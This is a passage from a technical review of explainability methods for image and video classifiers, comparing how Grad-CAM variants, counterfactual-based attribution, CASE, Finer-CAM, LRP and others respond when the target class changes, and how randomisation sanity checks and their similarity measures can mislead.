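It also doesn't show that the weighting matters, because it has no max-contrast map for comparison. On images with two dominant classes, the two schemes should give nearly the same result. Wang and Wang did not compare their method with other leading contrastive methods. They told the paper's reviewers that many of those methods address a different question, how to change an image into another class. Eriksson and colleagues accept this defence. They add that sending gradients back from the softmax output was already common, so the paper's main contribution is the proof of what this does.

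### Confident predictions

Eriksson and colleagues also ran the bird test on the images that the original had left out, those in which the runner-up had a probability below 0.1. The top class started with an average relative probability of 0.985. Blurring everything except its positive regions changed this to 0.981 with the ordinary map and 0.979 with the weighted map. Keeping only its negative regions lowered it to 0.442 with the ordinary map and 0.351 with the weighted map, so the weighted map did somewhat better there. Because the starting probability was already close to 1, the positive half of the test could hardly have shown a difference between the maps.

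The maps also look alike in these images. One reason is that the remaining probability is often spread over many unlikely classes, whose maps cancel when averaged, much as in mean contrast. Another is that gradients tend to be larger for classes with higher logits. In 1,000 random ImageNet images, Eriksson and colleagues found that a dominant class's gradient can be about three to four times as large as the others, so subtracting the others changes little. They suggest scaling the maps to the same magnitude before subtracting, but that could bring back the errors that rescaling causes in contrastive LRP.

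The result depends on whether one rival stands out from the rest, not on high confidence in itself, because the weights don't depend on the target's logit. Adding 10 to the cat's logit makes the model almost certain, but the dog's weight stays at 0.982 and the pattern of the map doesn't change. If a user already knows which rival matters, such as the correct class of a misclassified image, subtracting that class's map directly is simpler.

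### Heatmaps, FullGrad and transformers

Eriksson and colleagues did not fully reproduce Wang and Wang's heatmaps. Wang and Wang reported that ordinary maps have much larger positive areas than negative ones, but in Eriksson and colleagues' ordinary Grad-CAM maps, the negative areas were much larger in every image they selected. Wang and Wang don't explain how they drew their heatmaps, so the cause of the discrepancy remains unclear. As in the original paper, the weighted maps for the top two classes were almost complementary, while the ordinary maps differed mainly in intensity. One weighted map marked a few spots in the background of a bird photograph, which may mean that the model relied on them.

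FullGrad, which adds the contributions of each layer's biases to gradient times input, did not work without a further correction. It normally takes absolute values, which breaks the linearity the proof needs. When Eriksson and colleagues removed that step, every score in the map was negative. Normalising the scores made the maps readable, but zero then no longer separated evidence for a class from evidence against it, so they left FullGrad out of the blurring test.

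Most Grad-CAM maps for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer fine-tuned on food photographs, had no visible connection to the image. The few good examples came from layers that Eriksson and colleagues had picked separately for different images. They blame the poor maps on the way transformers mix information between distant patches.

Gradient-weighted attention rollout, a close relative of Chefer's method, did better. On a plate of pad thai and rice, it marked the noodles for one class and the rice for the other, and starting from the probability instead of the logit made the maps more detailed. On another photograph, where one class dominated many rivals whose probabilities were about 0.05, the contrastive map looked like the ordinary one. This evidence consists of a few pictures. The proof doesn't apply to this method either, because the method multiplies the gradient-weighted attention matrices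 of several layers, which is not linear. The map of the probability is therefore not a weighted difference of the logit maps.

### Swapping evidence between two versions of an image

Blurred and blanked images look unlike anything in a classifier's training data, so the classifier's output may change because of the damage rather than the missing evidence. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues, 2021) replaces features instead of removing them.

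1. A separately trained image generator, called a cycle-GAN, translates a real image of one class into a similar image of another class. The translated image is the counterfactual. The researchers keep it only if the classifier gives the new class a probability of at least 0.8.
2. An attribution method scores the pixels, and the researchers select the highest-scoring ones.
3. They copy the selected region from the real image into the counterfactual and measure how much the original class's probability recovers.
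4. They repeat this for regions of increasing size. The area under the resulting curve, the DAC score, is high if a small region is enough to restore the original prediction.

Suppose each feature in the cat photograph occupies its own patch, and the generator turns the cat into a dog by removing its stripes. The counterfactual has logits of 3 for "cat" and 5 for "dog". Copying the fur into it changes nothing, because both images have the same fur. Copying the stripes restores the logits to 5 and 4, and the model predicts "cat" again. So a map that ranks fur first does badly on this test, even if it correctly describes what supports "cat".

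Eckstein and colleagues also built contrastive versions of five attribution methods by using the counterfactual as the reference. Their version of Integrated Gradients, for example, follows a path between the real image and its counterfactual instead of starting from a blank image, so pixels that are the same in both get a score of zero.

They tested these methods on four datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits. Synapses contains electron microscope images of connections between fruit fly neurons, and the classifier has to identify which of six chemical transmitters each connection uses. In Disc-A, the class is whether the number of triangles is odd or even. Each Disc-B image contains two of three shapes, and the class is the missing shape. The table gives DAC scores on VGG-style networks, first with the counterfactual as the reference and then with the ordinary method.

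| Method | MNIST | Synapses | Disc-A | Disc-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.84 / 0.79 | 0.79 / 0.43 | 0.90 / 0.70 | 0.91 / 0.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.83 / 0.77 | 0.75 / 0.56 | 0.90 / 0.69 | 0.91 / 0.48 |
| Gradient times input | 0.82 / 0.77 | 0.65 / 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.72 | 0.91 / 0.60 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.78 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.52 | 0.79 / 0.48 | 0.88 / 0.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.73 / 0.52 | 0.62 / 0.28 | 0.95 / 0.43 | 0.95 / 0.80 |
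| Plain difference between the images | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Random map | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The counterfactual version scores better in every comparison. Ordinary Grad-CAM scores well below a random map on Synapses but is the best ordinary method on Disc-B, so the ranking of the ordinary methods depends heavily on the task.

Much of the improvement comes from knowing where the two images differ. Copying a pixel can matter only if it differs between the images, and only the counterfactual versions have that information. The plain difference between the images, which doesn't use the classifier, ties for first on MNIST and comes close to the best score on both Disc datasets. It beats every attribution method on a ResNet trained on MNIST. The clearest evidence that attribution adds something comes from Synapses, where DeepLIFT scores 0.79 and the plain difference scores 0.63.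 The generator for Synapses also changes brightness in ways that matter little to the classifier.

Disc-A also shows that a contrastive question can have several correct answers. If an image contains three triangles, removing any one makes the number even. The map marks whichever triangle the generator changed, although the other two matter just as much.

### The cost of making counterfactuals

The method needs one cycle-GAN for each pair of classes, and training each one took about five days on a single GPU. MNIST's ten classes required 45 cycle-GANs, and ImageNet's 1,000 classes would require 499,500. The two classes must also look fairly similar, since a generator is unlikely to turn a mouse into a tree convincingly. Eckstein and colleagues drop the images that the generator fails to translate, which could bias the results towards easy cases. A generator may also learn only some of the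 ways two classes differ.

Later work has tried to make counterfactuals with less computation. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, search within a generative model's compact representation of the image, because changing the pixels directly tends to flip the prediction through alterations that nobody can see. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (2026) reports that three independent classifiers all shifted their predictions in the intended direction when given the altered tissue images. That would be unlikely if the changes merely exploited a quirk of one classifier.

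### Do the marked features exist in real images?

The strongest support for the swap method comes from fly biology. In *Neurotransmitter classification from electron microscopy images at synaptic sites in Drosophila melanogaster*, Eckstein, Bates and colleagues (2024) trained a network that identifies a synapse's transmitter with 87% accuracy, which human experts cannot do reliably from such images. Ordinary attribution maps did not help them understand how the network did this, because the highlighted areas were too large and varied too much. They used counterfactuals and a modified DeepLIFT instead, and found at least one visible difference between every pair of transmitters. They accepted a difference only if it appeared in both directions. For example, if the gap between the neurons became brighter when the generator turned a GABA synapse into an acetylcholine synapse, it had to become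 darker in the reverse translation.

They then looked for these differences in 222 real images of synapses that use acetylcholine, GABA or glutamate. Annotators outlined the relevant structures without knowing which transmitter the network had predicted. The measurements confirmed that acetylcholine synapses have a brighter gap than the other two types, glutamate synapses have larger vesicles (the sacs that hold the transmitter) than GABA synapses, and a T-shaped structure at the release site is darker in glutamate synapses than in acetylcholine synapses. These differences are therefore not artifacts of the generator. The swaps are separate evidence that the classifier responds to the marked regions, though a region can contain features other than the one a person notices.

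*QuAC*, the Funke Lab's 2024 successor to this method, also uses synthetic images of cells with different levels of protein aggregation. Because the researchers know how those classes differ, they can compare the marked regions with the true difference, which is impossible for most photographs.

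## Do newer saliency methods change their map when the target class changes?

Grad-CAM and its successors often mark largely the same pixels for a model's two most probable classes. Williamson and colleagues showed this with a target-switch test that does not need object boxes or generated images. However, this overlap can come from either a faulty method or a network that uses the same evidence for both classes.

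### The top-5% overlap test

For each image, Williamson and colleagues make one map for the most probable class and one for the second most probable. They keep the highest-scoring 5% of pixels in each map and calculate what share of those pixels appears in both. In a 224 by 224 image, 5% is about 2,500 pixels, so two maps that share 1,500 of them overlap by 60%.

They then apply a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the images by how far their overlap is from 50% and compares the ranks of those above 50% with the ranks of those below. The null hypothesis is that the median overlap is 50% or more. If the p-value is below 0.05, they reject this hypothesis and conclude that the method distinguishes the two classes on that network.

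The study covers four convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG-19, DenseNet-201 and ConvNeXt-Large) and two datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-100. For each pair of network and dataset, the researchers sampled 1,000 validation images and kept those the network classified correctly.

They compared their own method, CASE, with five established ones: Grad-CAM, LayerCAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM. The last three are other ways of weighting the feature maps. Grad-CAM++ gives more weight to positive gradients. Score-CAM masks the image with each feature map and measures the class's score, while Ablation-CAM switches each feature map off and measures how far the score falls. The table gives the p-values on ImageNet.

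| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | < 0.0001 | 1.00 | < 0.0001 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1.00 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1.00 | < 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

CASE passes on all four networks. The established methods pass in 10 of 20 cases, and five of those passes are on DenseNet. The researchers retrained DenseNet on CIFAR-100 from five random starting points, and every method passed each time. They did not test any version of LRP.

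### When overlap describes the network correctly

Grad-CAM's failure on ResNet-50 may not be a defect of the method. ResNet-50 averages its last feature maps over 7 by 7 positions before a single dense layer, so each position adds exactly Σ_k w_k A_k / 49 to a class's logit, where A_k is the activation of feature map k at that position and w_k is the class's weight for that map. When Grad-CAM is applied to these feature maps, as it usually is, it computes the same number before its final ReLU. Overlapping maps for two classes then mean that the same positions add most to both logits.

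*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) traces the overlap between classes' maps to the last layer's weights, which can be very similar when two classes are alike. In its example, the Grad-CAM maps of one photograph for "blue grosbeak" and "grandala" are nearly identical. Both birds have a blue body, which raises both logits, and they differ mainly in wing colour.

The second most probable class is often a close relative of the first, so some overlap between their maps is expected. Williamson and colleagues write that maps for "airplane" and "barbell" should differ more than maps for "terrier" and "poodle", but their test applies the same 50% threshold to every pair, regardless of how similar the classes are. In the network where fur is the only evidence for both "cat" and "dog", a perfect method would have an overlap of 100% and fail the test.

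### How far apart must two maps be?

The 50% threshold is arbitrary, and a small shift can cross it. Suppose the top 5% of pixels form one round patch, about 57 pixels wide in a standard image. Moving the patch by 23 pixels reduces the overlap to 50%. One cell of ResNet-50's 7 by 7 grid is 32 pixels wide, so a method can pass even if its highlight moves less than one cell and stays on the same animal.

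The p-values don't measure how strongly a map depends on the class. With hundreds of images, a median overlap only slightly below 50% could give a very small p-value. Grad-CAM's p-value of 0.87 on ConvNeXt is inconclusive, because failing to reject the null hypothesis does not prove that a method ignores the class. A p-value of 1.00 is more informative, because in a one-sided test it means the overlaps lie clearly above 50%. But a median overlap of 60% would be enough to produce it, and the two maps would then still differ in 40% of their top pixels.

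Passing is also weak evidence, because two random maps would share about 5% of their top pixels and pass easily. Score-CAM passes on ResNet, yet Williamson and colleagues describe its maps for their example photographs as often "visually identical or absent". If a map is blank, its top 5% depends on how the software breaks ties, so the overlap is meaningless.

### DenseNet passes on 32 of its 1,920 channels

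Williamson and colleagues suggest that DenseNet's features distinguish classes unusually well, but the result depends on which layer supplies the map. Each layer in a DenseNet appends its feature maps, or channels, to those from earlier layers. In the standard DenseNet-201, the last block starts with 896 channels and has 32 layers that add 32 channels each, so the classifier receives 896 + 32 × 32 = 1,920 channels. The researchers took their maps from the final convolution of the last layer, which outputs only 32 of these channels, so the maps leave out the other 1,888.

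Leaving out channels can make maps look more class-specific than the model is. If we drop fur from the example network's maps and keep only positive scores, the cat's map contains only stripes and the dog's map contains only the muzzle. The two maps don't overlap, even though fur supplies most of the evidence for both classes.

The researchers repeated the test on a normalisation layer that contains all 1,920 channels. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and LayerCAM then all had a p-value of 1.00, and only CASE and Score-CAM passed. This is the same pattern as on ResNet-50.

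They explain the difference by sparsity, because on average fewer than 20 channels are active in the convolution, compared with about 1,050 in the normalisation layer and several hundred in the other networks. But these counts alone do not show that the convolution is sparser, because the layers differ in size. Twenty active channels would be 63% of the convolution's 32, while 1,050 is 55% of the normalisation layer's 1,920. The experiment still shows that the choice of layer can reverse the result for most methods, even when the network and the images stay the same.

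### CASE removes a shared direction, not shared features

CASE is a modified Grad-CAM. It uses a table of the network's errors on held-out images to find the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target. It then averages the gradients of their logits and removes from the target's gradient the part that points in the direction of this average. If g is the target's gradient and m is the average, the remaining gradient is

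g − (g · m / |m|²) · m.

CASE multiplies this remainder by the activations, keeps the positive part and enlarges the map to the size of the image.

In the example network, with "dog" as the only contrast class, g is (2, 2, −1) and m is (2, −1, 1). Their dot product g · m is 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, and |m|² is 6, so CASE subtracts one sixth of the dog's weights from the cat's. The result is (1.67, 2.17, −1.17). Fur has the same weight for both classes, but CASE lowers the cat's weight for fur only from 2 to 1.67.

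The remaining gradient is at right angles to the dog's gradient, which means only that the products of their weights sum to zero. Fur contributes 3.33 to that sum, and stripes and muzzle contribute −2.17 and −1.17, which cancel it apart from rounding. Williamson and colleagues present the projection as an approximation to removing every feature that also supports a contrast class. The approximation is poor here because the two classes' weights for stripes and muzzle have opposite signs, which offsets most of the overlap from fur.

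Finer-CAM subtracts a similar class's scaled logit instead of projecting. It uses the gradient of y_c − γ · y_d, where y_c is the target's logit, y_d is the similar class's logit, and γ is 0.6 by default. It normally combines the results for three similar classes. The table compares the methods' scores on the example, after multiplying by the activations but before removing negative ones.

| Map for "cat" | Fur | Stripes | Muzzle |
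|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| CASE | 3.33 | 2.17 | −1.17 |
| Finer-CAM, γ = 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 | −1.6 |
| Full subtraction, γ = 1 | 0 | 3 | −2 |

CASE still ranks fur first, while Finer-CAM ranks stripes first. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) introduces ContrastiveCAMs, which are also based on full subtraction.

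Projection removes fur completely if fur is the only feature the contrast class uses. But it ignores how large the contrast class's weights are. If the cat's weights for fur and stripes are 2 and 1, and the dog's are 4 and 0, CASE gives fur a weight of 0, while the difference between the logits gives it −2 because fur favours "dog".

The map would be blank if the two gradients pointed in exactly the same direction. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps, and in every one at least one ten-thousandth of the gradient's length remained. So perfect alignment left none of these maps blank, but a map made from only the remaining 1% of a gradient would also pass this check. They also tried 1, 3, 5 and 10 contrast classes, and the number made little difference to the overlap.

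### Does CASE mark pixels that matter?

Williamson and colleagues also masked the top 5% of pixels in each map and measured how much the predicted class's probability fell. A larger fall suggests that those pixels mattered more to the prediction.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.192 | 0.113 | 0.136 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.187 | 0.124 | 0.140 | 0.102 |
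| Score-CAM | 0.206 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 0.147 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.170 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.135 |
| LayerCAM | 0.169 | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.154 |
| CASE | 0.205 | 0.116 | 0.141 | 0.132 |

On ConvNeXt, CASE clearly beats Ablation-CAM and LayerCAM. None of the differences on DenseNet or ResNet is statistically significant. On VGG, LayerCAM and Score-CAM beat CASE significantly. The paper's text also lists Grad-CAM++ among the methods that beat CASE on VGG, but Grad-CAM++'s average fall of 0.102 is lower than CASE's 0.132.

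Williamson and colleagues reply that the regions that distinguish two classes are not always those whose removal lowers confidence most. This is reasonable for a network with 1,000 classes. Fur doesn't distinguish cats from dogs, but removing it can lower the network's confidence in "cat" relative to hundreds of other classes. The test therefore measures whether the marked pixels support the predicted class against all the others, while CASE is meant to mark the pixels that distinguish it from a few similar classes.

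Zhang, Gu and colleagues propose a measure better suited to that purpose, called the relative confidence drop. It is the fall in the target class's probability minus the fall in the most similar class's probability. If masking a region lowers the probability of the target "cat" from 0.6 to 0.4 and that of "dog" from 0.3 to 0.1, the ordinary drop is 0.2 but the relative drop is 0, because the region supported both classes equally.

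They measured the relative drop on two bird datasets and one car dataset, after masking the top 5% of pixels. Adding their subtraction to Grad-CAM raised the drop from 0.174 to 0.192 on the larger bird dataset, from 0.101 to 0.112 on the smaller one, and from 0.055 to 0.060 on cars. LayerCAM and Score-CAM also improved on all three datasets. The gains are consistent but small, and the measure favours a method that subtracts similar classes. No one has published CASE's score on this measure.

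### Birds with known parts

With a synthetic dataset, researchers can check whether a map changes in the right way, because they know which parts of the image belong to each class. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, built 50 artificial bird species from interchangeable beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings. They trained the networks partly on birds with missing parts, so removing a part does not produce an image unlike those in training.

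The target-switch test uses two species that each share exactly two parts with the bird in the image, and the two pairs don't overlap. For example, one species might share its beak and tail, and the other its wings and feet. The map for the first species should then assign more importance to the beak and tail than the map for the second does, and less to the wings and feet. Each correct comparison earns half a point.

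They also check that the network uses these parts. They keep an image only if removing the beak and tail lowers the first species' logit more than removing the wings and feet does, and removing the wings and feet lowers the second species' logit more than removing the beak and tail does. A faithful map should then pass, so shared evidence is a much less likely explanation for failure than in the overlap test.

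Random maps score about 0.5 on average, and identical maps score 0 because neither part gains anything. Two positive maps with the same pattern but different brightness score 0.5. The score would therefore detect an LRP map that had collapsed to one pattern, even if its total still changed with the logit.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
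| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Gradient times input | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| RISE | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Chefer's method | not tested | not tested | 0.95 |

Grad-CAM distinguishes the species well on VGG16 but does no better than chance on the vision transformer. Chefer's method, which uses a form of LRP, has the highest score on the transformer. Its lead over Integrated Gradients is small, and the score for Integrated Gradients changed by 0.037 when Hesse and colleagues retrained the transformer. On VGG16, gradient times input gives the same map as LRP-0, so its score of 0.69 is also a reasonable estimate for LRP-0.

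Taking the absolute values of the attributions lowers the score of Integrated Gradients on all three networks. Hesse and colleagues suspect that negative attributions help identify the parts that do not belong to the target species.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) ran the same benchmark on ResNet-50. Its method finds where features such as "yellow beak" occur and multiplies those regions by an LRP map made with the epsilon rule. The method scored 0.92 for contrastivity, ahead of 0.85 for Score-CAM, 0.83 for Ablation-CAM and 0.68 for Grad-CAM.

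The comparison includes no plain LRP map, so it doesn't show how well LRP alone would do. It also leaves out Integrated Gradients, which scored 0.98 in the original study. Grad-CAM's score is 0.10 lower than in the original study, so gaps of that size between the two studies may come from differences in implementation.

### Runner-up and random classes in video

A method may produce similar maps for two similar classes because the classes share evidence or because the method is insensitive to the target class. Testing an unrelated class as well can help distinguish these explanations. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) did this in *READ* for VideoMamba, a video classifier. Like other state-space models, VideoMamba processes its input in sequence, updating a fixed-size internal state after each video patch.

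READ traces the final state back to the patches. Once the coefficients for a video are fixed, the state in each block is a sum of contributions, one per patch. READ measures how far each contribution points in the direction that raises the target's logit, then adds the results across blocks. The sum within a block is exact, but the estimate of its effect on the final logit is approximate because later blocks transform it. READ also reduces the scores of patches whose scores differ between blocks.

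The researchers compared READ with LayerCAM, Integrated Gradients and MambaLRP, which adapts LRP to state-space models. The table covers the small version of VideoMamba on Something-Something V2, a dataset of short clips of people handling objects. The first two numeric columns give the correlation between the map for the predicted class and the map for another class. The faithfulness score compares the target class's probability when the highest-scoring patches are restored first with its probability when they are removed first, and higher is better.

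| Method | Runner-up class | Random class | Clips whose map peaks in the first frame | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 0.71 | 0.70 | 89% | 0.302 |
| MambaLRP | 0.70 | −0.09 | 36% | 0.474 |
| READ | 0.45 | −0.03 | 7% | 0.390 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.32 | not reported | 11% | 0.217 |

LayerCAM and MambaLRP look equally insensitive to the target class when the predicted class's map is compared only with the runner-up's. When it is compared with a random class's map, LayerCAM's maps remain just as similar, but MambaLRP's correlation falls to about zero. Shared evidence is unlikely to explain LayerCAM's result, because a random class should share less evidence with the predicted class than the runner-up does. The difference between the methods holds across three datasets and three network sizes, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.77 for LayerCAM and −0.14 to 0.02 for MambaLRP.

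MambaLRP's low correlations do not prove that its maps distinguish between classes, though. A random class often has a negative logit, which can reverse the signs of an LRP map. If a method returned the same pattern for every class but reversed its signs for half of them, the correlations of 1 and −1 would average to zero. Sign reversal could not lower LayerCAM's average in this way, because LayerCAM keeps only positive scores. Averaging the absolute values of the correlations would show whether sign reversal lowered MambaLRP's average.

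MambaLRP's 0.70 for the runner-up may come partly from a bias towards early frames, rather than entirely from shared evidence. Such a bias makes the maps of any two classes more alike. VideoMamba's backward scan reads the first frame last, just before the classifier uses the state, and this can raise that frame's score whatever it contains. When Trędowicz and colleagues gave the network pure noise, MambaLRP still strongly favoured early frames, while READ showed almost no such preference on this dataset.

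READ's lower correlation of 0.45 may partly reflect its design too. In each block, it keeps only the 96 channels with the largest weights for the target class, so changing the class can change which channels it keeps. Its maps are also more concentrated than MambaLRP's, with half of the attribution in 1.9% of the patches, compared with 6.6% for MambaLRP.

The methods whose maps change most with the class are not the most faithful. Integrated Gradients has the lowest correlation for the runner-up and also the lowest faithfulness score. MambaLRP is the most faithful in all nine combinations of dataset and network size when the test ranks patches across the whole video. When the test ranks whole frames, READ does better in several settings, including the small network on the other two datasets.

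### Evidence for and against a class in vision transformers

Most class activation methods remove negative scores at the end, which deletes the muzzle from the cat's map. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) introduces BiCAM, a method that keeps the negative scores. It works on vision transformers, which use a special class token to collect information from all the image patches.

For a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, BiCAM's map for "tusker" marks the elephant as positive and the zebra as negative, and its map for "zebra" reverses the signs. To score a patch, BiCAM multiplies the class token's attention to the patch by the patch's value vector and by the gradient of the target class's logit with respect to the class token's output. It does this in each layer in the last two thirds of the network and adds the results, which gives the patch a positive or negative score.

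Su and Luo show this reversal only in example pictures and do not measure class sensitivity, but their localisation test gives indirect evidence of it. On PASCAL VOC, they compared BiCAM's positive regions with the target object and its negative regions with the other labelled objects, dividing the area each pair shared by the total area it covered. BiCAM scored 0.37 for the target and 0.26 for the other objects. On COCO, the scores were 0.30 and 0.11, so the negative regions match other objects much less well in crowded scenes.

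An LRP-based method, apparently Chefer's, scored only 0.17 for the target on VOC and 0.12 on COCO. Much of this gap may come from how the test turns a map into a region. Su and Luo scale each map to the range 0 to 1 and keep everything above 0.5, which leaves only a small area if a few patches score much higher than the rest. On ImageNet, 91% of the area the LRP-based method marked was on the object, but that area covered only 22% of the object. The figures for BiCAM were 59% and 93%.

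BiCAM also scored higher than the LRP-based method in a perturbation test that used both removal orders. The area between the two curves was 0.382 on ImageNet and 0.463 on VOC for BiCAM, compared with 0.340 and 0.403 for the LRP-based method. These results suggest that BiCAM better identifies the patches that matter, but the test doesn't compare maps for two classes.

*Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (2026) defines a class-sensitivity score for vision transformers. The score is high if the ranking of the patches changes substantially between the predicted class and an alternative one. A separate score measures how much confidence remains when only the top 10% of patches are visible, so a method can't do well on both merely by reordering the patches.

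### How does LRP compare with the newer methods?

There is no direct evidence that CASE separates classes better or worse than LRP. Williamson and colleagues left out contrastive LRP because it belongs to a different family of methods, and they acknowledge that they therefore can't claim CASE is generally better than contrastive methods. The random-logit test by Sixt and colleagues doesn't provide this evidence either, since it compares whole maps for a random class instead of the top 5% of pixels for the runner-up.

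LRP-0 would fail the overlap test, as Grad-CAM does, if it stopped at the output of ResNet-50's last convolutional block. There, it gives each position the same score as Grad-CAM does before its ReLU, apart from any share of the bias, so both methods would mark the same top pixels. If LRP-0 continued down to the input pixels, it would probably pass, because speckle would scatter its highest scores. The z+ rule would probably fail, even with an unrelated class. A pass would therefore not mean that LRP-0 gives the more useful map.

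For transformers, the evidence is more favourable to LRP, because Chefer's method had the highest score on ViT-B/16 in the test with artificial birds. In video, READ's maps change more than MambaLRP's when the target switches to the runner-up class, but MambaLRP is usually more accurate at identifying the patches that matter. A fair ranking would have to test LRP and the newer methods at the same layer of the same network, with both similar and unrelated classes as targets.

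## Can a map pass these tests without explaining the model?

A map can change with the target class and still explain nothing, since random dots redrawn for each class would change just as much. The best-known check on attribution methods, proposed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), has the same weakness. It replaces the model's learned weights with random ones and tests whether the map changes. A map that stays the same cannot depend on what the model learned.

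### Randomising the weights

In the cascading version of the check, the user randomises the output layer's weights, makes a new map of the same image, then randomises the next layer down as well, and continues until no trained layer is left. Another version randomises each layer separately and leaves the others intact. Adebayo and colleagues ran both on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and on small networks trained on digits and pictures of clothing.

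When layers were randomized, the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not. Sixt and colleagues found that a bug in the original code had exaggerated this result by keeping the latter two methods' maps identical even when the early layers were random. In their own test, guided backpropagation maps still did not change when only the last layer was random.

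For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. A bird stayed visible in the maps after several blocks of layers were randomized, and the absolute scores stayed correlated with the original ones. With the signs kept, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply gradients by the image, so even a random gradient gives a map that looks like the bird. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) also found this in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, where the multiplication carried the image's structure into the map whatever the model's parameters were.

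Adebayo and colleagues compared the attribution maps with the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model or training data. The output closely resembled some of the maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. A convincing outline of the object is therefore not evidence that a map depends on the model.

### How randomising differs from switching the target

*Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a comparison of attribution methods for climate science, treats both tests as forms of randomisation, because an explanation should change "if the model changes or if a different class is explained". But the tests change different things. Switching the target from "cat" to "dog" changes which last-layer weights the method starts from, but leaves all weights and activations the same. Randomising only the last layer is similar, because it replaces the weights for "cat" with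 random ones and keeps the features the same. Randomising earlier layers also changes the features.

A method can therefore pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a method adds up the maps for all classes and returns the same total whichever class the user picks. In the example network, it gives fur 8, stripes 1 and muzzle 0 for both "cat" and "dog". These scores change when the weights change, so the method passes the randomisation check, but it fails the class test because it ignores the target class. A program that draws a fixed pattern of dots for each class name passes the class test but fails the randomisation check, because the dots don't depend on the weights.

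LRP with the alpha-beta rule failed both tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Sixt and colleagues found that its maps, like those of Deep Taylor Decomposition and excitation backprop, kept an SSIM close to 1 with the original maps even when some convolutional layers were randomised. With the z+ rule, randomising the last layer sometimes only reversed the sign of the whole map, so Sixt and colleagues also compared each new map with an inverted copy of the original and reported the higher similarity. DeepLIFT passed, and the methods fell into the same two groups as in the random-logit test.

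### Why noise gets the best score

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped to develop LRP, replied in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They started from two kinds of test that gave conflicting results on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. In an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet images, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions one by one with a blurred copy and measured how far the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in this test, but the gradient methods did better under randomisation.

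Part of their explanation concerns SSIM. For matching patches of two maps A and B, it is

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where μ is a patch's average score, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ small constants. The covariance is high if the two maps are bright in the same places. Binder and colleagues prove that, when the averages are fixed and the covariance cannot be negative, the expected absolute SSIM is lowest if the covariance is zero. It is then at most C₂ / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂).

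Suppose both patches have a variance of 0.04 and C₂ is 0.0009. Identical patches have an SSIM of 1, while patches of unrelated noise have an SSIM of at most 0.0009 / 0.0809, or about 0.01. A lower SSIM counts as better, so a method that returns fresh noise each time gets a nearly perfect score. Shattered gradients resemble noise, so some of the gradient's success may come from speckle.

The same holds for Spearman rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between normalised maps. Two unrelated noise maps with an average of zero have an expected squared difference of 2, and the gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to this in the experiments. This fits the noise explanation, but two informative maps with no overlap could also score 2.

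Researchers only partly account for this. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, still lists SSIM and correlation as measures for the randomisation check. *Playing the network backward* leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues, but reports the rank correlation of absolute scores, which noise also minimises.

### How much of the gap does noise explain?

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the noise by averaging each map over 50 noisy copies of the image. The gradient maps then looked more alike before and after randomisation, while guided backpropagation and LRP with the z+ rule barely changed. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If averaging removed most of the noise, noise explains only about a tenth of the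 gap. Averaging over 50 copies may leave much of the noise, though the results changed little with up to 300.

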